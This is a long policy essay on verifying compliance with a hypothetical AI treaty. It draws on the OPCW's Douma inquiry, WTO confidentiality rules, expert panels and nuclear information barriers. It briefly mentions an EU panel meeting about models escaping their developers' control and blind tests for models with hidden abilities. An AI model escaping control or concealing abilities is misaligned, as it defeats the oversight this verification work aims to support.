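Other critics attacked the procedure. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues that the Director-General had no right to interfere once the inspectors had set out, and points out that no team leader signed the report. It also objects to the delay. The report took about ten months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* requires a final report within 30 days of the inspectors' return. However, the Fact-Finding Mission worked under the Director-General's general authority and Security Council resolutions, so it is debatable whether the deadline applied, and 30 days would have been too short for much of the engineering work.

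The briefing note's best point is that in March 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, voted down a proposal for all members of the mission to brief governments on the report. A briefing would have let governments question the people who had been to Douma.

Russia's main legal objection was that the member states had exceeded their powers by telling the OPCW to identify attackers. When the identification team asked Russia for evidence in 2022, Russia repeated this objection and supplied none. Western governments accepted both the team's authority and its conclusion. Even perfect samples would not have resolved this disagreement over the team's authority.

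Limits on the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate also delayed the OPCW's answer to Henderson. Arias said in 2019 that he had directed the engineer's assessment to the identification team because it pointed towards who was responsible, which the mission was not allowed to determine. Since the rebels had no helicopters, asking whether the cylinders had fallen from one was nearly the same as asking who had carried out the attack. The OPCW had split one technical question between two bodies, and it gave its fullest public answer almost four years after the mission's report.

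### What inspectors found after Assad

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW inspectors in. By January 2026 they had visited 19 sites, 15 of which Assad's government had never declared, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*. In May 2026 they found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the new government had by then handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Britain called the discovery further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia's delegate said the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and questioned how quickly it was assigning blame.

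The OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). In November its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The identification team has also continued its work on past attacks and released its fifth report in January 2026 (CBW Events, *OPCW institutional documents*).

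The munitions show that Assad's government lied about its chemical weapons, which makes its denials about Douma harder to believe. But they are not direct evidence about Douma, because they are rockets for sarin, and the question there is how two chlorine cylinders reached a roof and a bedroom. Medical workers from Douma gave more relevant evidence in early 2025, when they told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to deny the attack. The identification team had reported signs of such pressure in 2023. An AI secretariat should expect the same problem if it interviews engineers in front of their own government's officials.

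### A formal route for dissent

The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to attach "differing observations" to an inspection report. If the Fact-Finding Mission had attached Henderson's assessment along with a reply from its outside engineers, governments could have compared the two in March 2019 and would have had less reason to suspect the OPCW of hiding something.

An AI treaty could give anyone who had examined the evidence for an expert body the right to file a short written dissent, which the team would have to answer point by point. Governments would receive both texts with the report. If the dissent concerned a decisive point, an outside specialist would check the disputed calculation before publication. The treaty should also require a list of team members from the first day, to prevent later arguments about whether a dissenter had belonged to the team.

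A state accused of a breach would quote any dissent, and it might try to get a loyal engineer onto the team to write one. These are real drawbacks, but a leaked dissent with no reply attached does more damage. The treaty should also let the same experts answer every technical question the evidence raises, including those whose answers would point to a culprit.

### What would a split sample be for AI?

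For AI, a split sample would be a set of identical copies. Suppose inspectors want to test the model from B's disputed run. B's engineers copy the model's weights and the machine logs while the inspectors watch. Both sides calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the files. The inspectors seal a copy for each of two laboratories and leave a third with B. Each laboratory recalculates the hash before it starts, to confirm that both have the same files.

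In some ways this works better than it does with chemical samples, because copies do not decay or run out. But the hash only shows that nobody changed the files after the copying. B could hand over a weaker model, or logs it had edited the night before. B could make later editing detectable by sending the secretariat a hash of each day's logs during the run. Logs that were false from the start would still pass this check, so inspectors would also need to rerun part of the training.

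The secretariat could also copy the OPCW's use of blanks and controls. It could remove the names from B's logs and mix the logs with others from a run of known size. If a laboratory miscounted the known run, its figure for B would be less credible. Similar tests between disputes could determine which laboratories stay on the approved list. For capability tests, the secretariat could send out a model with a known hidden ability and see which laboratories find it. Blind testing would be harder with B's own model, since evaluators might recognise it from its answers.

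Custody would be the hardest part. Unlike a piece of contaminated concrete, which is useless as a weapon, a copy of the weights is the whole model, and a laboratory that lost it could not get it back. B would probably refuse to let a copy leave the country. The two laboratories might then have to run their tests separately in a secure room in B, without seeing each other's results until both had finished.

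## Who could serve as an independent expert on AI?

The two laboratories testing B's model would need staff whom both A and B trust. The OPCW has a long list of designated laboratories, partly because many chemists know how to analyse a sample. Far fewer people know how developers build the most advanced AI models, and most of them work for a few companies, mainly in the United States and China.

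Outsiders cannot learn much from what those companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on information about their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

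Outside specialists therefore depend on AI companies for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR examine their most capable internal models but approved which non-public information it could publish. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

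In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of that promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

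Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published in October 2026. Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at UK AISI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Such moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may be reluctant to embarrass it.

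### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed all three about a week before they published the letter. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers over a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

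The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He considered that communication his job. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been discussing with people outside OpenAI how companies could ensure their models can still be monitored. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and that senior staff knew about the work. All three denied leaking to the press.

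Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Wang's account is specific enough to check against the company's records, but no neutral person is known to have done so. Both sides could also be sincere about Korbak. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, so he may have followed the rules as he understood them even though his managers believed he had broken them.

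The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. Even so, an engineer who had watched security escort METR's main contact out of the building would probably be more careful with the next evaluator, whatever the reason for the dismissal. An AI treaty should therefore state what engineers may tell inspectors, let inspectors choose whom to interview, and forbid employers from punishing truthful answers.

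### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU has written some of the most detailed independence rules for AI experts. Its Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

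The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and share the EU's single market. No country may have more than three members. On the Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members come from those countries, and the other 11 include two Americans and one Chinese national.

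During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that others might reasonably think compromises them, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. However, the regulation sets no cooling-off period, so a researcher could move directly from a provider to the panel, or from the panel to a provider.

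The scope of the ban on contracts is also unclear. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, which now has an agreement with OpenAI. He serves in a personal capacity, and the rule mentions only the expert's own contracts, not an employer's. Nothing suggests that he has broken the rule. The Commission can keep him off tasks that involve OpenAI, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a member in his position may vote on them, leaving that to the panel's rules of procedure.

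The panel has two main powers:

- **Qualified alerts.** If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, a simple majority (31 of 60) can send the AI Office a formal warning. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert.
- **Information requests.** The member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company if a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The request must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that it asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office can refuse.

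Only the member leading the task and two contributors may see documents obtained this way. Up to 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence behind it. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it makes the full panel's vote a weaker check than it seems.

The panel is also more independent of companies than of the Commission, which appoints its members, helps run its secretariat and assigns its tasks. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently are not paid for it. This dependence on the Commission may be acceptable for a body that advises a regulator, but in a treaty dispute to which the EU was a party, the other side would have good reason to object to it.

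By late November 2026, the panel had done little that would test these powers. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It first met in person on 23 November, when it was still deciding the scope of its initial work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no qualified alert. A treaty would need its experts in place before the first accusation, and the EU took almost a year after opening applications in June 2025 to appoint its panel, then nearly six more months to reach this point.

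### The UN's panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws on more countries but has less power. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members, with no more than two from any country or employer. It produces one main report a year that summarises existing research without recommending policies. It has no role in disputes and cannot demand documents or investigate a company. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so even if it did have a role in disputes, it might not be able to consider whether a model could help build a weapon.

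The UN chose the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through expert screening and a political decision. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General then proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They include experts from Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

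Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the public has not seen these disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's preliminary report, released in mid-2026, included no declarations from individual members. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not give the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report relied heavily on developers' assessments of their own models after warning against doing so.

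Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this shows that companies or donors influenced the panel. Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea. They want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor controls. These measures seem right for a treaty body too, because a government that lost a dispute would look for any undisclosed tie.

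### Industry experts under the Montreal Protocol

By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets people with company ties serve as experts if they disclose their interests. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises governments on what could replace those chemicals, and the people who know most about this often work for or advise the companies that make or use them. One committee co-chair, Helen Tope, declares to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, that she works as a consultant for both governments and industry.

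Governments nominate the members, and a meeting of all the treaty's parties appoints them for up to four years. About half should come from developing countries. According to UNEP's *TEAP Primer*, members serve voluntarily and must reach their conclusions by consensus, with any minority views included in the report.

UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* define a conflict of interest as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity, or that gives someone an unfair advantage. A pending job application counts, but a strong opinion, a past job that can no longer affect the member's work, and the possibility of applying for a job do not. Members may keep an interest confidential in some cases, for example to protect commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all related discussions.

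If members cannot resolve a conflict by talking, the panel can exclude a member from a piece of work by a three-quarters vote. On a panel of 20, the other 19 vote and 15 must agree, so any five can block the exclusion. The threshold protects an unpopular expert, but it would also protect a member whom a few colleagues from the same industry wanted to keep.

| | EU Scientific Panel | UN panel on AI | TEAP |
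|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | 40 | 18 to 22, plus committees of about 20 |
| Who appoints | European Commission | UN General Assembly | Meeting of the treaty's parties |
| Company employees | Not from AI providers | Not barred, must disclose | Allowed, must disclose |
| Main work | Advice and alerts to a regulator | Annual report | Technical reports for governments |

TEAP can be relaxed about who its members work for because its terms of reference forbid it to assess the merit of a country's plans, and it has no role in deciding whether a country has broken the treaty. It can also balance members whose employers favour different technologies. Balance would be harder in AI, since engineers from rival developers might all prefer a rule that counts fewer operations. An AI treaty could still use a panel like TEAP to keep its counting annex up to date, with governments approving each change,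 but the same people should not decide whether B's run was over the limit.

### Ways to choose experts for a dispute

An AI treaty could keep a roster of qualified people and let each side strike some of them. In the WTO's second hormones case, the parties between them objected to all but one of 35 candidates. If each party had been able to remove only ten names, without giving reasons, at least 15 would have been left, and the parties would have avoided months of argument over each objection. However, both sides may strike the best-known specialists and leave people who are acceptable mainly because they are little known. If only six people on the roster understand a particular type of chip, three strikes each could remove them all, so the treaty should limit strikes within each speciality.

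If the parties cannot agree on an expert, a neutral authority must choose from the remaining names, so that no party can block a case by rejecting everyone. The World Bank did this when it appointed an engineer for the Baglihar dam, and the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration often helps to appoint arbitrators. But an official who knows little about AI may choose famous researchers with no experience counting the operations in a training run. The authority would therefore need technical advisers, and it would also need a short deadline.

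A rule about experts' current employers, shareholdings and research funding would be more useful than one that admits only experts from third countries. Excluding American and Chinese nationals would remove only three of the EU panel's 60 members, but nationality is a poor indicator of independence. A French engineer may own shares in an American AI company, and China might not regard any citizen of a NATO country as neutral. Nationality would be useful as an additional limit for whoever leads the team.

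Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest with past and future employers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its terms for embedded assessors. A long wait before joining an expert body would leave experts with outdated knowledge, because AI changes quickly. An engineer who had to wait two years would be about three times as far behind the frontier as CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be. It would be better to admit recent employees once they have sold their shares, but keep them off cases involving their old company for several years. A ban on working for either side after a case could be longer, provided the treaty body pays for it.

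A and B could also each send a national team. Both would analyse the same logs under one protocol and compare their results item by item, as the two laboratories in the hacking example compared tasks. Neither team would need to claim to be neutral, and a neutral expert would examine only the points where they differed. American and Soviet scientists did something similar when they measured explosions at each other's test sites. But government engineers may again be reluctant to concede anything, and B would have to show its logs to a rival state. Paired teams therefore work best on questions with one right answer, such as how many operations appear in a log.

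Permanent staff are probably the best choice for routine counting. A secretariat could hire engineers early in their careers and train them on practice runs whose size it already knew. They would not depend on AI companies for their income, and they would be available on the first day of a dispute. But companies would try to hire the good ones, and staff who never worked on a new model would lose touch with how developers train models. Fixed-term posts for people from industry and a computing cluster owned by the secretariat would help.

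### Would strict rules exclude the people who know most?

Some of the experts would need to come from the leading AI companies, though how much this matters depends on the technical question. Counting chips, reading power records and rerunning part of a training run take skill, but many engineers outside those companies have it or could learn it. Getting a model to show its full ability on a hacking test is harder for outsiders, because the people who trained the model may know about tools and prompts that no outsider has tried. If an expert body excluded them altogether, it might report that the model lacked an ability its developers had already seen.

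But experts can learn from insiders without letting them decide. Under TEAP's rules, a member who is recused from work because of a conflict of interest may still answer colleagues' questions about it. The WTO's ruling on the hormones experts is compatible with this. B's engineers could explain their logs and suggest better prompts, as long as people with no current tie to either side ran the tests and wrote the findings.

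Making insiders full members of an expert panel would not guarantee candour. An engineer who still works for the developer concerned knows more than anyone on the panel, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement, own shares in the company or fear dismissal. The same engineer would be more useful as a witness with legal protection than as a panel member whose employer has an interest in the result.

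## How can confidential evidence be shown to judges and experts?

B's engineers can hardly explain their training run without discussing logs and code that B wants to keep from A. The experts cannot check B's figure of 30% utilisation if B shows them nothing, but if B shows them everything, A may learn how to build a better model. Technical methods can check some claims while hiding the confidential material from everyone, but courts and inspectors have mostly relied on rules that let a few people see it and forbid them to pass it on.

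### Locked rooms and approved readers

WTO disputes over aircraft have produced some of the most detailed rules for handling confidential evidence. In 1998 a panel began hearing Brazil's complaint that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets, which Canada's Bombardier and Brazil's Embraer both made. Canada asked for special protection because the evidence included financial details that would be useful to a competitor. The panel's rules, in an annex to the WTO's *Canada* (1999), cover business confidential information (BCI), the commercial secrets that a party submits on condition that only certain people may see them.

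The party that submits a document decides whether to label it business confidential information (BCI). If the panel thinks the label is unjustified, it can refuse to consider the document unless the party removes the label. The party must normally also supply an edited version or a summary that conveys the substance. Readers of the full text had to sign a declaration of non-disclosure, and neither government could nominate anyone who worked for an aircraft manufacturer.

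Canada wanted all the confidential documents to stay at the WTO in Geneva, but Brazil argued that having to read them there would make it very hard to prepare a reply. The panel let each side keep a copy of the other's documents in a safe at its Geneva mission. It also required each side to make its own documents available at its embassy in the other's capital.

The much larger dispute between the United States and the EU over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus added a second tier. The 2012 rules for one stage of the WTO's Airbus case, *European Communities and Certain Member States*, created a category of "highly sensitive business information" (HSBI) for secrets whose release could cause exceptional harm, such as an aircraft's actual price or production cost.

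Each side could name up to 50 people to read the other's highly sensitive business information (HSBI), while other governments that had joined the case could name none. The United States kept its HSBI in a locked room at its mission to the EU in Brussels, and the EU kept its own at its delegation in Washington. Approved readers could visit between nine and five on working days. They signed a log, used computers with no network connection, and could take away only handwritten notes or aggregated figures. When the case ended, officials had to destroy the computers' hard drives.

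The 2012 rules also limited what a party could label HSBI. An index of price movements did not qualify, because it does not reveal actual prices. The panel could not disclose secrets in its report, but it could state conclusions drawn from them. The public version of a later appeal ruling, the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2018), omits the BCI and marks the omissions.

Enforcement is the weak point, because each government is responsible for its own readers of the confidential evidence. In 2013 the EU alleged that the United States had broken the rules and gained unauthorised access to European secrets. The panel had to rule on these complaints in the middle of the case.

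### When a party refuses anyway

In the regional jet case, Canada got nearly all the protection it had requested for confidential evidence, then argued that the protection was inadequate and withheld evidence. Some of that evidence concerned a government programme that had given Bombardier $87 million. Canada blacked out so much of some documents that the panel called them "simply of no value", and it withheld others as cabinet secrets without explaining why they needed protection. Brazil had enough other evidence to show that the programme rewarded exports, so Canada lost on that point.

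Canada also refused to reveal the terms on which its export bank had financed a sale to the airline ASA. Brazil had much less evidence of its own about this sale. It asked the panel to draw an adverse inference, meaning to conclude that the missing information would have hurt Canada's case, but the panel declined.

On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that governments must give panels the information they request. It also held that Canada could not ask for confidentiality rules and then reject them, and that panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal to provide information. It might well have drawn such an inference itself, but it found no legal error in the panel's caution. Canada's refusal therefore worked for a time, though Brazil brought a second case in 2001 and won part of it.

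The United States warned during the appeal that letting governments choose what to reveal would favour the more secretive ones. An AI treaty would be especially exposed to this problem, because B holds almost all the evidence about its own training run. The treaty should therefore set the confidentiality rules from the start, so that B cannot spend months negotiating them and then declare them inadequate.

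### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Labels on documents are less useful in an inspection, because inspectors see whatever is in the room. Even clothes and personal belongings can become sources of information, according to the OPCW's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017), which expands on the Confidentiality Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and must work in the least intrusive way that still achieves the inspection's aims. A state can designate information about itself as confidential, but must not use this right to conceal a breach.

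Managed access applies the same principle to a building. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, and it can have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach.

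B could use similar measures in its data centre. It could cover the screens, ban phones, and let inspectors choose 20 of its 200 rows and count the chips in them, leaving the other 180 unseen. If B had understated the number of chips in 20 rows, inspectors choosing at random would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one of those rows. If B had hidden all its extra chips in a single row, however, the chance of finding it would be only 10%.

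No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Convention, so these rules have not been tested on a host state trying to hide a violation.

The OPCW's Director-General also investigates leaks and can discipline staff, who sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If two governments, or a government and the secretariat, cannot resolve a dispute over confidentiality, they can take it to the Confidentiality Commission, whose 20 members act in a personal capacity. Members practised handling such a dispute at the commission's eighteenth meeting (OPCW, 2016), but no real case is publicly known. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a state whose secret leaked could expect an investigation but probably no compensation.

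Confidentiality rules can also discourage honest dissent, as the leaks about Douma showed. An AI treaty should make clear that inspectors do not break these rules by sending a written objection to the treaty body through official channels.

### A reader who answers one question

A party may not want even the judges to read its most sensitive documents. In exceptional cases, the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many arbitrators follow, allow the tribunal to appoint an independent expert to read a document and report on whether the party has good grounds for withholding it. In *Guyana v. Suriname*, a maritime boundary case decided in 2007, the tribunal similarly appointed a Belgian lawyer, Hans van Houtte, to review material from Dutch archives that Suriname wanted to withhold or redact.

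The arbitration rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization let an adviser read a trade secret and answer specific questions about it without revealing it to the other party or the arbitrators. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels can similarly use an expert review group, which may receive confidential information that the parties do not see. The owner must provide a summary if someone asks for the information, according to the WTO's guide to its case law.

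An independent reader would have been useful in the Bosnia genocide case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995 and wanted to use records of the Supreme Defence Council, which oversaw the Yugoslav army. Serbia had given the full records to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which let Serbia black out parts of the public version to protect national security. Bosnia asked the ICJ to obtain the full text.

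The ICJ declined, pointing out that Bosnia had extensive other evidence, especially from the war crimes tribunal. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the missing passages, but its 2007 judgment did not openly draw any. The court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it.

The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, as he later did in *Pulp Mills*. He thought that if the court would not demand the documents, it should at least have made it easier for Bosnia to prove its case. This seems right, because judges cannot know that a passage is unimportant until someone has read it. An independent reader could have told the court whether the missing passages concerned Serbia's control over Bosnian Serb forces, without quoting them.

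For B's training run, the question could be how many operations the chips performed on each of the 40 days. A's engineers could write a program to calculate this from the logs. The reader would run it, and B would check that the output contained only the 40 totals before A received them. This would protect the logs well, and A would not have to trust the reader's arithmetic. But A's engineers would never see the logs, so they could not follow up on anything odd in them. The reader would therefore need enough expertise to notice anything odd, and permission to report it.

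### Which AI evidence needs which protection?

An AI treaty could match the form of access to the damage a leak would do:

| Evidence | What a leak could reveal | Possible form of access |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | The size and location of B's computing capacity | A's approved experts read them under BCI rules |
| Training logs | The scale of each stage, and parts of B's method | A few of A's experts read extracts under HSBI rules, and an independent reader checks the rest |
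| Training code | B's method in full | Independent experts read it in a secure room in B |
| Model weights | The model itself | An independent laboratory tests the model on machines in B, and nobody takes a copy |
| Dangerous test results | Working attacks or help with weapons | Independent specialists read the full records, and both governments receive scores and a summary |

Weights are the most valuable item on this list, but people cannot memorise them. A model with 250 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at two bytes each, so B mainly has to stop anyone from connecting a device. An important idea in the code might be only a few lines long, and a good engineer could remember it after one reading, so code needs stricter limits than weights on who reads it.

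Dangerous test results need to be kept secret, even from A's and B's own officials. If B's model wrote a working attack on a power grid, A can argue that the model is over the limit without seeing the attack, as long as an independent specialist confirms that the attack works and that the model did not copy it.

B might offer a written description of its code instead of the code itself, but the description may leave out something important. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes FST, a program that American prosecutors used to interpret DNA evidence. An audit of its code found that FST left out some of the data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt and was not disclosed in the documentation. A New Jersey court considered this finding when it granted access to the code of a similar program, TrueAllele. But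 courts refused such access in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings covered in the paper.

Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who cannot examine a model's weights may learn as much by querying it, given enough computing power and records of how people have used it. An AI tribunal could therefore start by asking B for the least sensitive evidence likely to answer the question, and ask for more if that fell short.

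### What a rival's expert remembers

These rules can make an expert hand back documents, but the expert will still remember what was in them. This was less of a problem in the aircraft disputes, because a trade lawyer who remembers the price of an Airbus does not build aircraft. A government engineer from A who reads B's code, however, might later advise A's own AI companies.

The treaty could bar experts from such work for several years, or allow only citizens of other countries to see the most sensitive material. Both measures would help, but B could not reliably check that A was enforcing the bar, and experts from other countries would become targets for hackers and spies. A leak would also be hard to prove, since a company in A that started using B's method could say it had discovered the method itself. Merely learning that an approach works could save a rival months of experiments.

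A reading room in B's embassy in A's capital would be convenient for A's experts, but it would put B's logs within easy reach of A's intelligence services, so B would probably insist on a room at home or in a third country. Waiting a year before showing the logs would make them less valuable to a rival, but that delay would be too long for a treaty meant to stop dangerous training.

### Answering evidence a party cannot see

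Secrecy can also make a hearing unfair. In the Boeing case, the Appellate Body held that each party is entitled to know the case it has to make or answer. A WTO panel later applied similar reasoning in a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. Ukraine had relied on expert reports without supplying the data behind them, and Australia argued that it could not test the reports' claims. The panel, which had adopted extra rules to protect confidential information, asked Ukraine for the data. The panel and the parties received the datasets and some of the computer code in late 2014.

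A party that cannot see the evidence may receive a summary, but the other side often writes it and can leave out whatever is inconvenient. In some British court cases, a government law officer, normally the Attorney General, appoints a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate to read secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of someone who may not see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. An engineer who did this job for A could spot an error in B's logs but could not ask A's other specialists what it meant.

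Secrecy is a more serious problem when the evidence belongs to the accuser, A, than when it belongs to the accused, B. A may lose a good argument because it cannot read B's logs, but B can still defend itself. B may be unable to defend itself at all if A's case depends on secret intelligence. An AI tribunal should therefore never find a breach based on evidence whose substance B has not had a chance to answer. If A will not release even a summary of its intelligence, the treaty body could still use that intelligence to decide where to send inspectors, as the IAEA did with satellite pictures of North Korea.

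## Can a claim be checked without revealing the secret behind it?

With reading rooms, independent readers and special advocates, someone still sees the secret and will remember it. Nuclear weapons scientists have been looking for a way to avoid this since the late 1980s. Past treaties limited warheads indirectly, by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Under a treaty that limited the warheads themselves, inspectors would have to tell genuine warheads from fakes, but no government will let foreign inspectors learn how its warheads work.

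The usual solution is an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed, limited result. In a simple version, a radiation detector and a small computer sit in a sealed box next to a warhead. The computer compares the radiation with an agreed standard, and the inspectors see only a green or red light.

### Attributes and templates

Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two kinds of test. An attribute test checks for properties that warheads have in common, such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The thresholds are not secret, so the measuring device doesn't need to store sensitive data between inspections, and both sides can try it out on unclassified samples. But a pass shows only that the object meets every threshold, and something other than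 a warhead might meet them too.

A template comparison checks whether an object matches a reference warhead that the inspectors believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from deployed missiles. This method is harder to fool and can distinguish between types of warhead. In a blind trial, one American system distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. However, the template is a secret that somebody has to guard between inspections, and if the reference warhead is a fake, a later match doesn't show that the object is genuine.

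An attribute test would check whether a training run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A template comparison would check whether a model is the same one that B trained in March. Template comparison is easier for AI than for warheads, because a hash can show that two files are identical without revealing their contents.

### What the nuclear projects built

Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for the Agency to inspect plutonium from nuclear weapons. Their device tested whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether it contained less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, as weapons-grade plutonium does. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), the United States paid for the device and Russian scientists built it. They finished it after the initiative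 had ended and demonstrated it on several kilograms of plutonium to a joint audience at Sarov, in Russia, in June 2009. They ran it in a secure mode and an open mode, which presumably let the audience compare the device's lights with the measurements behind them.

The three parties also drafted a model inspection agreement, but neither government negotiated a real one with the IAEA. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report on a seminar with two former IAEA officials, mentions a technical problem that the project never solved: if one party checked the equipment thoroughly enough to trust it, the others might trust it less.

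The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They built a portable, battery-powered device from ordinary commercial parts. It gives a pass if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. They tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its calculations, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

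One reason became clear in a 2010 exercise in which Norwegians played inspectors at a British weapons establishment. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how the warhead container was made and gave little information about the room where the detector would go. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the hosts could fake a reading. An inspector of B's AI chips would have the same difficulty, even with a perfect operation counter, if B refused to show how the chips were connected.

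In 2011, China's main nuclear weapons laboratory completed its own device, which tests six attributes of plutonium. Both leading AI powers therefore have engineers who have built an information barrier, though they have apparently never built one together.

### Why neither side trusts the box

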